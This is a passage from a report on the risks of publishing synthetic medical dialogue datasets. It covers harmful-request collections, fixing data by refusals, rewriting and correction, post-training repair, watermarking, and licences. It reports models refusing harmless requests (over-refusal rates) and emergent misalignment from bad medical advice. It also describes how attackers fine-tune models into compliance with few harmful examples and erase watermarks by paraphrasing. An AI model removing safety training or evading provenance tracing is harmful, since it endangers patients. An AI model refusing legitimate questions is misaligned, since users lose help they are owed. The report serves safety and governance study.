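The dataset contains no answers, so it is not a manual. D'addario calls it a "Penetration Testing Kit rather than a Fraud Cookbook", after the tests in which security experts attack a system to find its flaws. But several open medical models already answer most dangerous questions, so someone could use one to fill in the answers and then train another model to comply with such requests. The misuse D'addario considers in most detail is a bot that generates more malicious requests to harass other systems.

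Leaving out the answers is therefore a weak safeguard. Even so, publication gives this kind of attacker little advantage. In Asif and Amiri's experiments, a small set of harmful examples was enough to make a model comply with most harmful requests, so an attacker does not need 214,219 of them.

D'addario claims that wrongdoers already know the material. This is plausible for people inside the health service, since an administrator who rigs purchases doesn't need a dataset to learn how purchasing works. It is less convincing for some of the other characters Grok-4 played, such as an extremist who spreads conspiracy theories or a relative who exploits a patient. D'addario supports the claim by describing how familiar wrongdoers are with the system, but provides no interviews or records of real fraud.

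D'addario also argues that the hard part of health care fraud is getting the access to commit it, not thinking of the request. This holds for embezzlement, which requires control over money, but less well for two other categories in the dataset, fake outbreak alerts and phishing messages that imitate the Ministry of Health. An outsider could attempt either with a convincing text and a list of addresses.

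D'addario argues that AI developers do not know the material and that publication passes "insider knowledge" to the people who defend these systems. But that knowledge came from Grok-4, which was given instructions that mentioned waiting lists, types of clinic and records systems, and D'addario describes no review by people who work in the health service. Any developer could have used Grok-4 to generate similar requests, which weakens the claim that developers lacked access to the material. Any wrongdoer could have done the same, which supports D'addario's argument that publication adds little risk.

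Developers may still have overlooked these problems, and a large organised collection would save them work. D'addario did not report how often existing chatbots comply with the requests, so it is unknown whether the collection exposes a serious weakness. Researchers could find out by testing a sample of the requests on several models. People who work in the Brazilian system would need to check the sample first, since some of the schemes may not work in practice.

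Publishing *Medical Malice* probably added little risk, mainly because a commercial model could write the requests for anyone who asked. The benefit is plausible but unproven. This argument doesn't apply to every collection of harmful requests. Someone could act on an answer to one of MedHarm's poisoning questions without working in a hospital, and MedHarm's makers plan to restrict access to it. The same caution would have made sense for the requests in *Medical Malice* about obtaining opioids and sedatives without a prescription, which D'addario could have withheld while publishing the rest.

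### How two teams answered the NeurIPS question on safeguards

Authors submitting to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, must state on a checklist whether they describe safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". According to the guidelines, "N/A" means the paper poses no such risk. For risky models, the guidelines suggest usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters.

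Two papers from 2026 on medical dialogue gave different answers, but two papers are too few to show how medical AI researchers usually respond.

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) released 116 conversations between simulated patients and language models acting as therapists, with ratings by two licensed practitioners. Their documentation prohibits using the release to diagnose or treat people or to replace professional care. It also describes the dataset's limits and four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to respond to a crisis. These measures inform users but do not prevent misuse, and anyone can download the conversations for free under CC BY 4.0.

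An experiment in the same paper is a good reason to take the question seriously. Huang and colleagues also built a system that trains a model by rewarding good therapy and penalising unsafe behaviour. A language model graded the conversations, and they measured safety as the average rate of the four kinds of violation. Training with both parts of the reward reduced the rate from 0.38 to 0.13, but the rate was 0.43 when the reward covered only therapeutic skill. The main comparison used only 20 conversations for each version of the model, so the small rise above 0.38 may be chance. The gap between 0.13 and 0.43 is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a careless developer could use the same system to train a chatbot that is more skilful at therapy but no safer than before.

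Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*, answered "N/A" to one checklist question and left the justification blank. Their system interviews a patient, updates the probability of each disease after every reply, and ends by listing the five most likely diagnoses. They published the code and data. In response to a separate checklist question, they said the paper discusses the system's possible effects on society.

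Saley and colleagues' answer is defensible if "misuse" means deliberate harm, since a program that asks about coughs and fevers would be of little use to a criminal. But a company could offer it to patients without a doctor to check its output, and some patients would act on a wrong diagnosis. The checklist mentions harm from technology that "is being used as intended but gives incorrect results" only in its guidelines on societal impact, which require authors to discuss a risk but not to put any safeguard in place. Saley and colleagues could therefore follow the guidelines without saying how they would protect patients from a careless developer.

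## Can the dataset itself make the resulting chatbot safer?

A publisher can make a dialogue dataset safer by adding examples of good refusals, rewriting dangerous answers and correcting errors. In experiments, all three made the trained models safer, usually with little loss of medical ability. These changes help only if the builder trains on the data as published, so they protect against carelessness, but a malicious builder can delete the safe examples.

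### Adding safe refusals

In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used 1,800 harmful requests, written by language models, to teach medical models to refuse. Each request asks for something that would break one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, such as hiding a medical error. GPT-4 wrote a reply to each request that declines and briefly explains why. The team checked the text by hand, and 25 doctors reviewed samples of the requests.

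The team trained three open medical models on 900 of the examples and kept the other 900 for testing. After training, the models complied less with harmful requests and did about as well as before on medical exams. Training on refusals about general subjects such as fraud also made the models safer on medical requests, but medical refusals worked better, and a mixture of both worked best.

Nine hundred examples would be a small addition to a set like MedSynth, which has 10,035 dialogues. However, Han and colleagues taught refusals to models that had already finished their medical training, whereas a publisher would mix the examples in with the dialogues. Mixing them in may work less well. Aloe's developers did so, and their model was still much less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedHarm.

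The test would also have given a perfect score to a model that refused every request, because GPT-3.5 graded how willingly each model complied and an outright refusal got the best possible score. The exams would expose such a model only if it refused exam questions too. And because the requests mostly concern misconduct by professionals, they barely test how a model responds to a patient who asks an ordinary question and needs a careful answer.

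### Rewriting unsafe answers

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, from November 2026, deals with patients' questions. In the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 100,000 answers from doctors on HealthCareMagic from 1 (safest) to 5. Only 27.68% scored 1 or 2, which counted as relatively safe.

The doctors' answers are scored as if a chatbot had written them, so prescribing a personal dose counts as practising medicine without a licence. An answer can score 3 just for leaving out a necessary warning. The 72% figure therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the doctors gave bad advice.

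Some answers, though, would be dangerous no matter who gave them. One student described a stiff jaw, shortness of breath and facial spasms, and feared tetanus. The original answer explained the disease and gave a vaccination schedule. The rewritten answer told the student to get emergency care immediately and not to drive there.

GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 answers in this way. Its instructions were to keep accurate and useful information, avoid definite diagnoses and personal prescriptions, and recommend urgent care where appropriate. Five clinicians then reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites in three rounds. They returned bad ones to the model with comments and rewrote by hand any that it couldn't fix.

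Reviewing 25,000 answers in three rounds takes at least 75,000 readings. At one minute each, that is 250 hours per clinician, or about six weeks of full-time work. Few publishers of free datasets could pay for this, so the team looked for a way to get more use from the reviewed answers.

### Selecting examples with a two-level method

The team used the 25,000 approved answers to choose good examples from a second pool of 25,000 that no clinician had reviewed. That pool contained 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 original ones with scores of 4 or 5. The selection program had no information about which answers were rewritten.

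The program gives each candidate a weight that sets how much it counts in training. It looks for the weights that produce the model best at predicting the approved answers:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^{*}(w);\,s_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(w)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,\ell(\theta;\,c_j)$$

Here *s*₁ to *s*_M are the approved answers, *c*₁ to *c*_N are the candidates, and *w*_j is the weight of candidate *j*, with the weights averaging 1. The usual fine-tuning loss is ℓ, and the model's parameters are θ. The right-hand part trains a model on the weighted candidates, and the left-hand part checks that model against the approved answers.

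Solving this exactly would require retraining the model every time the candidates' weights change. The program instead trains one model on the approved answers and the candidates together. Candidates that resemble the approved answers become easy to predict, so their loss falls and they gain weight, while candidates that conflict with the approved answers keep a high loss and lose weight. An extra penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples, which was a problem with an earlier method called SEAL. The program then keeps the 80% of candidates with the highest weights.

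The team fine-tuned two models on the results. The safe rate is the share of the 466 patient questions in PatientSafetyBench that a model answered safely. The health score measures the quality of its answers on HealthBench, a test that uses grading criteria physicians wrote. Higher is better for both.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B health score | Llama-3.1-8B safe rate (%) | Qwen3-8B health score | Qwen3-8B safe rate (%) |
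|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 15.10 | 57.30 | 30.78 | 79.83 |
| Random 20,000 | 14.58 | 62.88 | 31.23 | 81.76 |
| 20,000 chosen by SEAL | 18.85 | 64.67 | 31.32 | 82.62 |
| 20,000 chosen by the new method | 19.04 | 69.31 | 31.78 | 85.62 |

The new method beat plain fine-tuning on all the candidate examples by 12 points for Llama. But dropping a fifth of the examples at random also beat it, by almost 6 points, even though this should have left the mix of good and bad answers unchanged. Random selection is therefore the fairer comparison, and the new method beat it by 6.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen. The new method's lead over SEAL for Llama is about 22 questions in a single training run, so it could be chance.

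The experiment was also easier than real use. Exactly a fifth of the candidates were known to be dangerous, and the program discarded exactly a fifth, but a real publisher wouldn't know how many to discard. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the safe candidates and the approved answers, so the program may partly have learned to recognise its style. A rival method that selects by word patterns did no better than chance, which is some evidence against this explanation. Still, the method might work less well on a fully synthetic set, where the good and bad dialogues usually have the same author.

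A second experiment varied the share of safe data in training. The safe set combined the 25,000 approved answers with the 20,000 selected ones, and the rest of the training used 50,000 unscreened consultations.

| Share of training from the safe set | Llama-3.1-8B health score | Llama-3.1-8B safe rate (%) | Qwen3-8B health score | Qwen3-8B safe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.94 | 37.98 | 33.46 | 69.74 |
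| 25% | 20.51 | 42.71 | 33.89 | 71.89 |
| 50% | 21.28 | 55.58 | 34.20 | 78.54 |
| 75% | 20.10 | 64.16 | 33.19 | 82.62 |
| 100% | 19.80 | 74.68 | 33.02 | 86.27 |

Moving from an even mixture to safe data alone lowered Llama's health score by 1.5 points and raised its safety score by 19 points. The team describes this as a trade-off because the health score peaks at an even mixture, but the loss is small, and safe data alone is clearly the better choice for a chatbot that talks to patients.

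Rewriting probably improved safety more than selection did. Llama's safe rate was 57.30% after training on the candidates, most of which GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, and 37.98% after training on unscreened consultations. The two runs differed in other ways, including the questions, but the 19-point gap is three times the gain from selection over chance.

Two weaknesses limit what a publisher can conclude. The paper reports no scores for either model before fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether any version preserved the model's original safety, despite the claim in the title. The rewriting instructions also followed the five kinds of risk that PatientSafetyBench tests, which probably raised the scores of the models trained on the rewrites. The grading seems sound, since clinicians agreed with GPT-4's safety labels on 88.8% of 480 answers.

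### Correcting wrong answers instead of deleting them

A publisher who finds bad answers in a dataset can delete or replace them. Epifano compared the two approaches on the mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat that produced emergent misalignment. Deleting a random quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance over three training runs. Having a language model correct the same quarter lowered the rate to 19.5%, and correcting half lowered it to 14.1%.

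Deleting half of the bad answers produced a worse model than correcting a quarter of them, at 26.3% against 19.5%, even though deletion left a smaller share of bad answers in the file (33% against 37.5%). The overall share of bad answers therefore can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that after any amount of deletion, every medical answer still in the file was bad, so the model was never trained on good medical advice.

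Other versions of the experiment support this. When the rewriting model reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept the bad advice, misalignment did not fall. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate fell to 23.1%, which was still higher than with correction. Correction also reduced misalignment more than deletion did for a second model and for bad financial advice. Models trained on the corrected data also gave much better answers to new medical questions.

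Corrections can also help after release. Briefly training the misaligned model further on 1,712 corrected answers took it from 28.5% to 2.4%, compared with 14.9% for the same number of ordinary chat examples. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrections to the original answers. So a publisher who discovers errors late could issue a file of corrections, and builders could train on it without starting again.

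The bad advice in these experiments was deliberate and made up half of the data. Correcting a published dataset with scattered accidental errors would mainly improve accuracy. Epifano also did not check whether the corrected models still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data, as some models have after other remedies.

### Repairing the model after training

Some damage is easier to fix in the model than in the data. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a repair that requires no further training. SPECTRA finds the refusal direction in the activations of the original, safer model and edits the fine-tuned model's parameters to strengthen that direction. The edit acts mainly on patterns of activity that harmful prompts produce, so it should have little effect on responses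 to harmless prompts.

The team tested medical versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 2 on the 900 test requests in MedSafetyBench. SPECTRA cut the Llama model's compliance from 28.78% to 11.56% and the Gemma model's from 20.0% to 5.44%. Neither model's score changed on two medical question sets. Refusals of harmless instructions rose by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

General safety tests can miss medical harms. Before the repair, the medical Llama model refused all 100 requests on a standard test of general harm but complied with more than a quarter of the harmful medical requests.

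SPECTRA copies refusals from a safety-trained original model, so it doesn't suit a chatbot built on a base model. Each model needed its own settings, and both models tested are old. The harmless instructions were general, so nobody knows whether a repaired model would turn away a patient with a worrying but legitimate question. The chatbot's builder has to apply the repair, and a dataset's publisher can only recommend it.

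### Refusing too much

Stronger safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions that look like dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Many harmless medical questions also look dangerous. A parent who asks how much of a medicine is too much for a toddler may be dealing with an accidental overdose, and a refusal would delay urgent help.

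Crude methods of restoring refusals can make a model refuse many harmless requests. In tests by Chhabra and colleagues, five rival methods raised the refusal rate on harmless instructions by an average of between 7.5 and 94 percentage points, and at the upper end the model is useless.

However, mainstream models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions, and their bigger problem is answering too readily. *HealMed* (2026) measured outright refusals by four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu, so speakers of smaller languages may be refused more often. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence along with each question. Some of the questions were potentially hazardous, but a check of 1,600 answers found no refusals.

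Safety and helpfulness don't have to conflict. Nakao and Takemoto found that the 72 models in their robot tests refused 11.9% of harmless commands on average, and that safer models did not refuse noticeably more of them than unsafe ones. Some safer models were exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5%.

The content of the examples probably matters more than their number. MedSafetyBench's examples all end in refusal, so on their own they don't teach a model when to help. The rewritten HealthCareMagic answers combine useful information with warnings, and the models trained on them mostly responded the same way instead of refusing. A publisher could also pair each dangerous question with a similar harmless one that gets a full answer.

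### Labels and traceable marks

Labeling a dialogue "synthetic" normally has no effect on the model, because developers train on the conversation and leave the label out. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the words, doesn't make a chatbot safer either, but it could help an investigator establish which dataset a harmful chatbot was trained on.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's new models use a secret key to choose among next words that would work equally well. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it. The watermark is weaker in factual text, where only one word is right, so in a medical dialogue the small talk would carry more of it than the drug names and doses.

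Anthropic's mark shows that Claude probably helped to write a text, but it doesn't identify the dataset the text belongs to. To make a dataset identifiable, a publisher needs a private key. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword whole datasets using such a key, then fine-tuned other models on the marked versions. To test a suspect model, they asked it the dataset's questions and checked the words in its answers against the key, focusing on places where several words were plausible.

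A model that never saw the data should match the key about half the time, while a model trained on it matches slightly more often. With a large sample, even a slight excess is convincing. If each word were a single coin toss, a match rate of 51% over 40,000 words would be four standard deviations above chance, which would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tests.

On a set of medical questions and answers, the probability of the match arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸⁰ for two of three models. For the third, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, it was 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model also performed worse after training on the reworded text. The overlap between its answers and the reference answers was 0.17, compared with 0.30 after training on the original text. Rewording medical text could also change a dose or drop a "not", turning good advice into bad, so somebody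 would have to check for such errors.

The marks survive ordinary further training reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues trained one marked model on 2.94 million more general examples, and the evidence weakened but remained overwhelming. *SLIM* (2026) and *LexiMark* (2025) report similar results for other kinds of mark. LexiMark, which swaps individual words, had a detection score of 97.0% before further training and 93.7% after, where 50% is chance. But detection scored 87.3% even without marks, so the marks account for only part of the high scores.

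Rewording a text usually removes its watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased a watermark of the type Anthropic uses from 58 of 59 texts. *VOW* (2026) tested several schemes and found none that stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing. If a builder rewords a dataset before training, the model probably won't inherit a watermark.

Watermark tests can also lead to false accusations. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that had been paraphrased but had never carried a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a subtler error in tests that give a model some watermarked text and check which word it predicts next. A model that writes like the one used to reword the text and add the watermark will often predict the watermarked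 word, even if it never trained on the data. This could easily happen with medical chatbots, because many are built on the same few open models. Zhang and colleagues had no false alarms in 12 checks, which is encouraging, but 12 checks are far too few to settle a dispute over a patient's injury. An investigator should run the same test on related models known not to have been trained on the dataset.

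### What a builder can undo

A malicious builder can remove any safeguard a publisher adds to the dataset. Refusals and labels are plain text in an open file, the original HealthCareMagic answers are still public, and paraphrasing erases most watermarks.

A careless builder is more likely to train on whatever the main file contains, so publishers should mix the safe examples into that file. An optional safety file would mostly help builders who were already careful.

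A builder may weaken the effect without meaning to by combining several datasets. In the HealthCareMagic experiment, training on one part safe data to three parts unscreened consultations raised Llama's safe rate only from 38.0% to 42.7%. Most of the improvement came when safe data made up at least half of the training data, and a publisher can't control what else a builder adds.

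## Can a licence forbid unsafe uses?

A publisher can write a licence that forbids almost any use of a dataset, including use in a chatbot that advises patients, but the ban often won't bind anyone if a language model wrote the dialogues. A licence usually relies on copyright, and text written entirely by a machine probably has no copyright protection in the United States or most of the European Union. That leaves contract law, which binds people who accepted the terms but may not reach someone who found a copy elsewhere.

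### Permissive, non-commercial, research-only and behavioural-use terms

A permissive licence allows almost any use, as long as users keep the copyright notice or credit the source. The MIT licence, a software licence, lets people "deal in the Software without restriction". Omi Health chose this licence for 10,000 synthetic examples it used to train a model to summarise consultations.

Creative Commons licences are standard texts for sharing creative work. The attribution version (CC BY) is permissive. INESC TEC's *Dataset of synthetic clinical notes in European Portuguese* uses the share-alike version (CC BY-SA), which requires anyone who publishes an adapted copy to offer it on the same terms. This requirement keeps the data open but doesn't prevent unsafe uses.

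The non-commercial version allows only uses "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It would stop a company from selling an unsafe chatbot but not a volunteer from giving one away.

Research-only terms are narrower still. The ethics statement in *EMSDialog* limits its emergency dialogues to "research use only" and warns against relying on the dataset alone for diagnosis or emergency decisions. Such terms can leave it unclear whether a company may sell a model that somebody trained on the data for research. Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025) discusses a licence that closes this gap by also limiting the trained models to "non-commercial research purposes only". The article suggests that courts may be less willing to excuse commercial use when the wording is that clear.

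A behavioural-use licence permits copying but forbids named uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL licence as one that restricts certain applications and requires anyone who passes the material on to impose the same restrictions. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind.

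The table covers three sets of synthetic medical dialogues and three related sets of synthetic health data.

| Dataset or publisher | Contents | Published terms | Do the terms allow a commercial chatbot for patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omi Health | 10,000 medical dialogues with summaries | MIT | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | 116 simulated therapy conversations | CC BY 4.0 | The licence does, but the documentation prohibits treating people |
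| *EMSDialog* | 4,414 emergency dialogues | Statement limiting the data to research | No |
| Oren and colleagues | 16,500 PTSD case histories | CC BY 4.0 | The licence does, but the paper calls clinical decision models inappropriate |
| INESC TEC | Portuguese clinical notes | CC BY-SA | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Simulated phone and health records | Apache 2.0 | Yes |

Five of the six datasets have standard licences that don't list any forbidden uses, including the two whose publishers discourage clinical uses in the accompanying documents. A developer could reasonably rely on the licence, so publishers who want developers to follow a restriction should put it there.

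### Medical advice in the OpenRAIL licences

The Open RAIL-M licence from BigScience (2022), an international research collaboration, forbids using a model to "provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". The ban also covers modified versions. Anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version, or lets the public use it online, must include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement and tell users about them.

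The clause bans medical advice altogether, so a developer who fine-tunes a model under this licence on medical dialogues and opens it to patients breaks the terms, even with clinical supervision and thorough testing. The RAIL Initiative advises users who have fixed a model's limitations to ask the licensor for separate permission. It is unclear whether the clause forbids a tool that interprets test results for a doctor to check.

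An OpenRAIL licence doesn't necessarily include a medical clause. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, written for image generators, omits two of BigScience's restrictions but keeps the one on medical advice. OpenRAIL++-M is a blank template in which each licensor writes its own list. The RAIL licence for finished applications has a narrower restriction, on medical diagnosis without human oversight. That wording would suit a dialogue set better because a careful builder could comply by adding human oversight.

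A dataset publisher can't simply attach BigScience's licence, because its terms exclude data ("The Data is not licensed under this License"). The RAIL Initiative uses the name OpenRAIL-D for a version that covers data, but its page of sample licences offers texts only for models, source code and end users. A publisher would have to adapt one of these, preferably with a lawyer's help.

BigScience's terms could still apply to a dialogue set if a model under its licence generated the dialogues. The licence forbids using the model's output in ways that break its terms. It also counts a second model as a derivative if someone trains it on synthetic data from the first to make it perform similarly. On paper, the ban on medical advice could then apply to a chatbot trained on the dialogues. But NoteChat and MedSynth used OpenAI's models, so these terms don't apply to them.

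### The ImpACT licence and WildChat-50M

It can be hard to establish which terms apply to a dataset such as WildChat-50M, a collection of some 125 million general chat transcripts. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) promised to approve researchers before giving them access and to release the data under the ImpACT licence, a behavioural-use licence from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They added that the licences of the models they had used would also apply.

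However, Feuer and Hegde's code repository puts all code and data "authored by us" under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and leaves other data under its original licences. More than 50 language models wrote the new replies in the collection. If those replies count as "authored by" Feuer and Hegde, the paper and the repository give conflicting terms for them. If not, readers have to work out the terms from dozens of model licences.

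ImpACT comes in three versions, and a licensor picks one based on the material's risk. According to Ai2's summary, users may pass on low-risk data and anything they build from it, but with medium-risk data they may pass on only what they build. Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* allows only internal use, so a company could not offer the public a chatbot trained on high-risk data.

Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) doesn't mention medical advice, but two of its restrictions could apply to an unsafe medical chatbot. One forbids bots that don't disclose that their text is machine-generated, which would cover a chatbot posing as a human doctor. The other forbids fully automated decision-making unless the builder has done "the requisite diligence" and added safeguards, following industry best practice, to prevent or reduce harmful outputs.

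The second restriction comes closer than BigScience's clause to forbidding a chatbot without guardrails, because a builder can comply by adding them. The word "decision-making" weakens it, because if a chatbot tells a patient to double a dose and she does, the company could argue that she made the decision. A licence for medical dialogues would need to mention advice to patients explicitly.

Ai2's summary and its legal text also differ on what counts as a derivative of a dataset. The summary includes a model trained on the data. The 2024 legal text defines derivatives using US copyright law, so a model trained on uncopyrighted dialogues may fall outside the definition. But the restrictions also cover use of the data itself, including for training, so someone who trained a chatbot for a forbidden purpose could still be in breach.

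Restrictions can hinder legitimate users. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) announced that Dolma, a large text collection for training language models, would move from ImpACT to a permissive licence that requires only attribution. The new terms were also available to people who had already downloaded Dolma under ImpACT. Researchers had found unexpected uses for Dolma, such as predicting what data companies had used to train closed models, and told Ai2 that they needed more flexibility. Their feedback led to the change, which is evidence that careful users notice licence terms. The decision provides little evidence about whether the restrictions had prevented any harm.

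### Does machine-written text have copyright?

Suppose a laboratory uses a commercial model to write 10,000 consultations, edits none of them, and publishes them under a licence that allows only research use. Someone reposts the files on another website without the licence. A company downloads that copy, trains a chatbot on it and sells the chatbot to patients. Can the laboratory stop the company?

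Copyright would be the laboratory's best tool, because it applies even to people who never agreed to a licence. But in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The US Copyright Office had concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. On that view, nobody holds copyright in the wording of the laboratory's dialogues.

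EU law leads to much the same answer, though the reasoning differs. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, copyright protects a work only if it is its author's "own intellectual creation". A Prague court applied this test in 2023 and refused protection to an image made from a prompt. Ireland's copyright statute is an exception, because it protects computer-generated works and treats whoever arranged for their creation as the author. It is unclear how that rule fits with the EU standard.

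The laboratory has two possible replies. First, a person may own the original selection and arrangement of a collection even if nobody owns the items in it. MedSynth's makers chose how many cases to generate for each diagnosis. But a choice that mostly follows the frequency of insurance codes may not be creative enough to be protected. Protection for the selection also would not cover individual dialogues.

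Second, people may have contributed to the text. If clinicians had rewritten the dialogues, copyright could cover their changes. Careful human editing therefore makes a dataset both safer to train on and easier to protect with a licence. People may also have written the source material. NoteChat's conversations start from journal case reports, so a dialogue that closely followed a report's wording could infringe the rights of the journal or the report's authors.

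People write real consultations, so copyright is easier to claim in them than in synthetic dialogues. According to Hugging Face's *medical dialog*, a copy of the MedDialog collection, all copyright belongs to the consultation websites the data came from. Those websites would have a better copyright claim against a chatbot company than the laboratory would, even though only the laboratory tried to restrict use.

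Even if the laboratory held copyright, it might lose in court. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled, on the facts before them, that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, which needs no permission. In the EU, a 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for data analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. A clear ban on commercial training might count as a reservation, but only if the laboratory owned some right to reserve.

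Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons non-commercial licence expressly imposes no conditions on uses that "could lawfully be made without permission". If no copyright or related right covers the dialogues, a company needs no permission to use them, and the licence's ban on commercial use does not apply.

### Does the database right fill the gap?

The EU also gives the maker of a database a separate 15-year right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it, provided the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The right does not require a human author, so it seems at first to suit a machine-written dataset.

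The Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), a dispute over lists of runners in horse races, that investment in *creating* the contents doesn't count. The roughly $4,500 spent on generating MedSynth would therefore probably not count. The court also excluded checks made while the data are being created. Clinicians' review of a finished collection to keep it reliable has a better chance of counting, although a publisher would need to show that it was a separate stage.

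The right is also reserved for makers based in the EU, so the University of Virginia team behind *EMSDialog* could not claim it. The United States has no equivalent. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that hard work alone does not create copyright in a collection of facts.

### Can a contract bind the company?

A contract can restrict what someone does with material that nobody owns, but only if that person agreed to the contract. ImpACT treats anyone who accesses or uses the data as having accepted the terms. US courts usually look for reasonable notice and some sign of agreement. Clicking "I accept" generally meets that standard, while a link to the terms at the bottom of a page often doesn't.

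In the example, the company saw no terms, so the laboratory probably has no contract with it. The laboratory might be able to sue whoever copied the files, if that person accepted the terms and can be found, but that wouldn't take the chatbot away from patients.

The laboratory's position is much stronger if the company downloaded the data from the original page and clicked to accept the licence. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings while assuming that the listings had no copyright. The buyer had paid for the consumer version, which allowed only non-commercial use, and put the listings online for profit. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that the owner of a database with neither copyright nor database protection may still limit its use by contract, subject to national law.

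Other US courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022, a different appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google for this reason. Genius didn't own the lyrics but had tried to use its terms to stop others from copying them.

A ban on giving medical advice might survive this objection better than a ban on copying or commercial use. Copyright never controlled who may advise patients, so a promise not to advise them is harder to dismiss as a copyright restriction rewritten as a contract term. Behavioural-use terms may therefore be easier to enforce than non-commercial ones, but only against someone who accepted them.

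A publisher that sued and won might still achieve little. Contract damages normally compensate the publisher's loss, and the publisher of a free dataset has hardly any. An order to stop using the data would be more useful. ImpACT states that misuse causes Ai2 irreparable harm and that Ai2 may seek such an order, but a judge would decide independently whether to grant it. The order also might not cover a model trained on the data. ImpACT requires a user whose licence ends to delete the data and stop using any derivatives that violate the restrictions, but it is unclear whether such a model is a derivative.

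### Terms of the company whose model wrote the dialogues

The laboratory also accepted OpenAI's terms when it generated the dialogues. These terms give the customer any rights OpenAI has in the output, but forbid using that output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. A narrow tool that writes clinical notes might not compete with a general chatbot. A chatbot that answers patients' questions is more likely to compete, since many people ask ChatGPT the same things.

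This restriction protects OpenAI's business but would do little for patients, because it depends on whether a medical chatbot competes with ChatGPT rather than whether it is safe. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, are more relevant because they forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. But they govern the use of OpenAI's services, and the company in the example runs its own model.

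The company also made no agreement with OpenAI about these dialogues, because the laboratory generated them. OpenAI could close the laboratory's account for breaking its terms, but that would punish the laboratory, which tried to restrict the data.

Some dataset makers avoid this layer of terms. *Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization* (2026) describes 8,800 consultations produced entirely with open-weight models under permissive licences. This simplifies the legal position for honest users, but it also removes a restriction that might have applied to a careless builder.

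### How licences get lost

Datasets often lack licence terms, as in the example. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites, and that more than half of those listed were wrong. The audit covered text datasets in general, so the rates for medical dialogues may differ.

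Combining datasets makes the problem worse. Someone who merges five dialogue sets into one training file may give the result a single licence, usually without asking the five publishers. A builder who trains on the merged file in good faith cannot easily tell that one of the five sets was licensed for research only.

A model's licence may be just as unreliable a guide to its training data. Legaltech News advises companies to avoid training data and trained models with share-alike terms, because those terms might require them to share what they build. This advice helps only if the file still has its share-alike label when the company downloads it.

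### What enforcement looks like

The RAIL Initiative recommends contacting the offender first, because the breach may be a mistake, then asking the hosting platform to remove the material, and going to court only as a last resort. A platform can act quickly and doesn't have to settle whether machine-written text has copyright. But it can remove only what it hosts, such as a copied dataset or an open-weight model, and not a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers.

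ImpACT also lets Ai2 announce publicly that an offender broke the use restrictions and lost its licence, if the offender hasn't put things right within 30 days. The threat might worry a company with hospital customers, but somebody who runs a fake clinic under an invented name can ignore it.

All of these steps depend on detecting the breach, which is hard when builders don't disclose their training data and publishers of free datasets have little money to investigate. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that the benefit of responsible AI licences will depend heavily on whether tools exist to track compliance. A watermark in the dialogues could provide some evidence if it survived.

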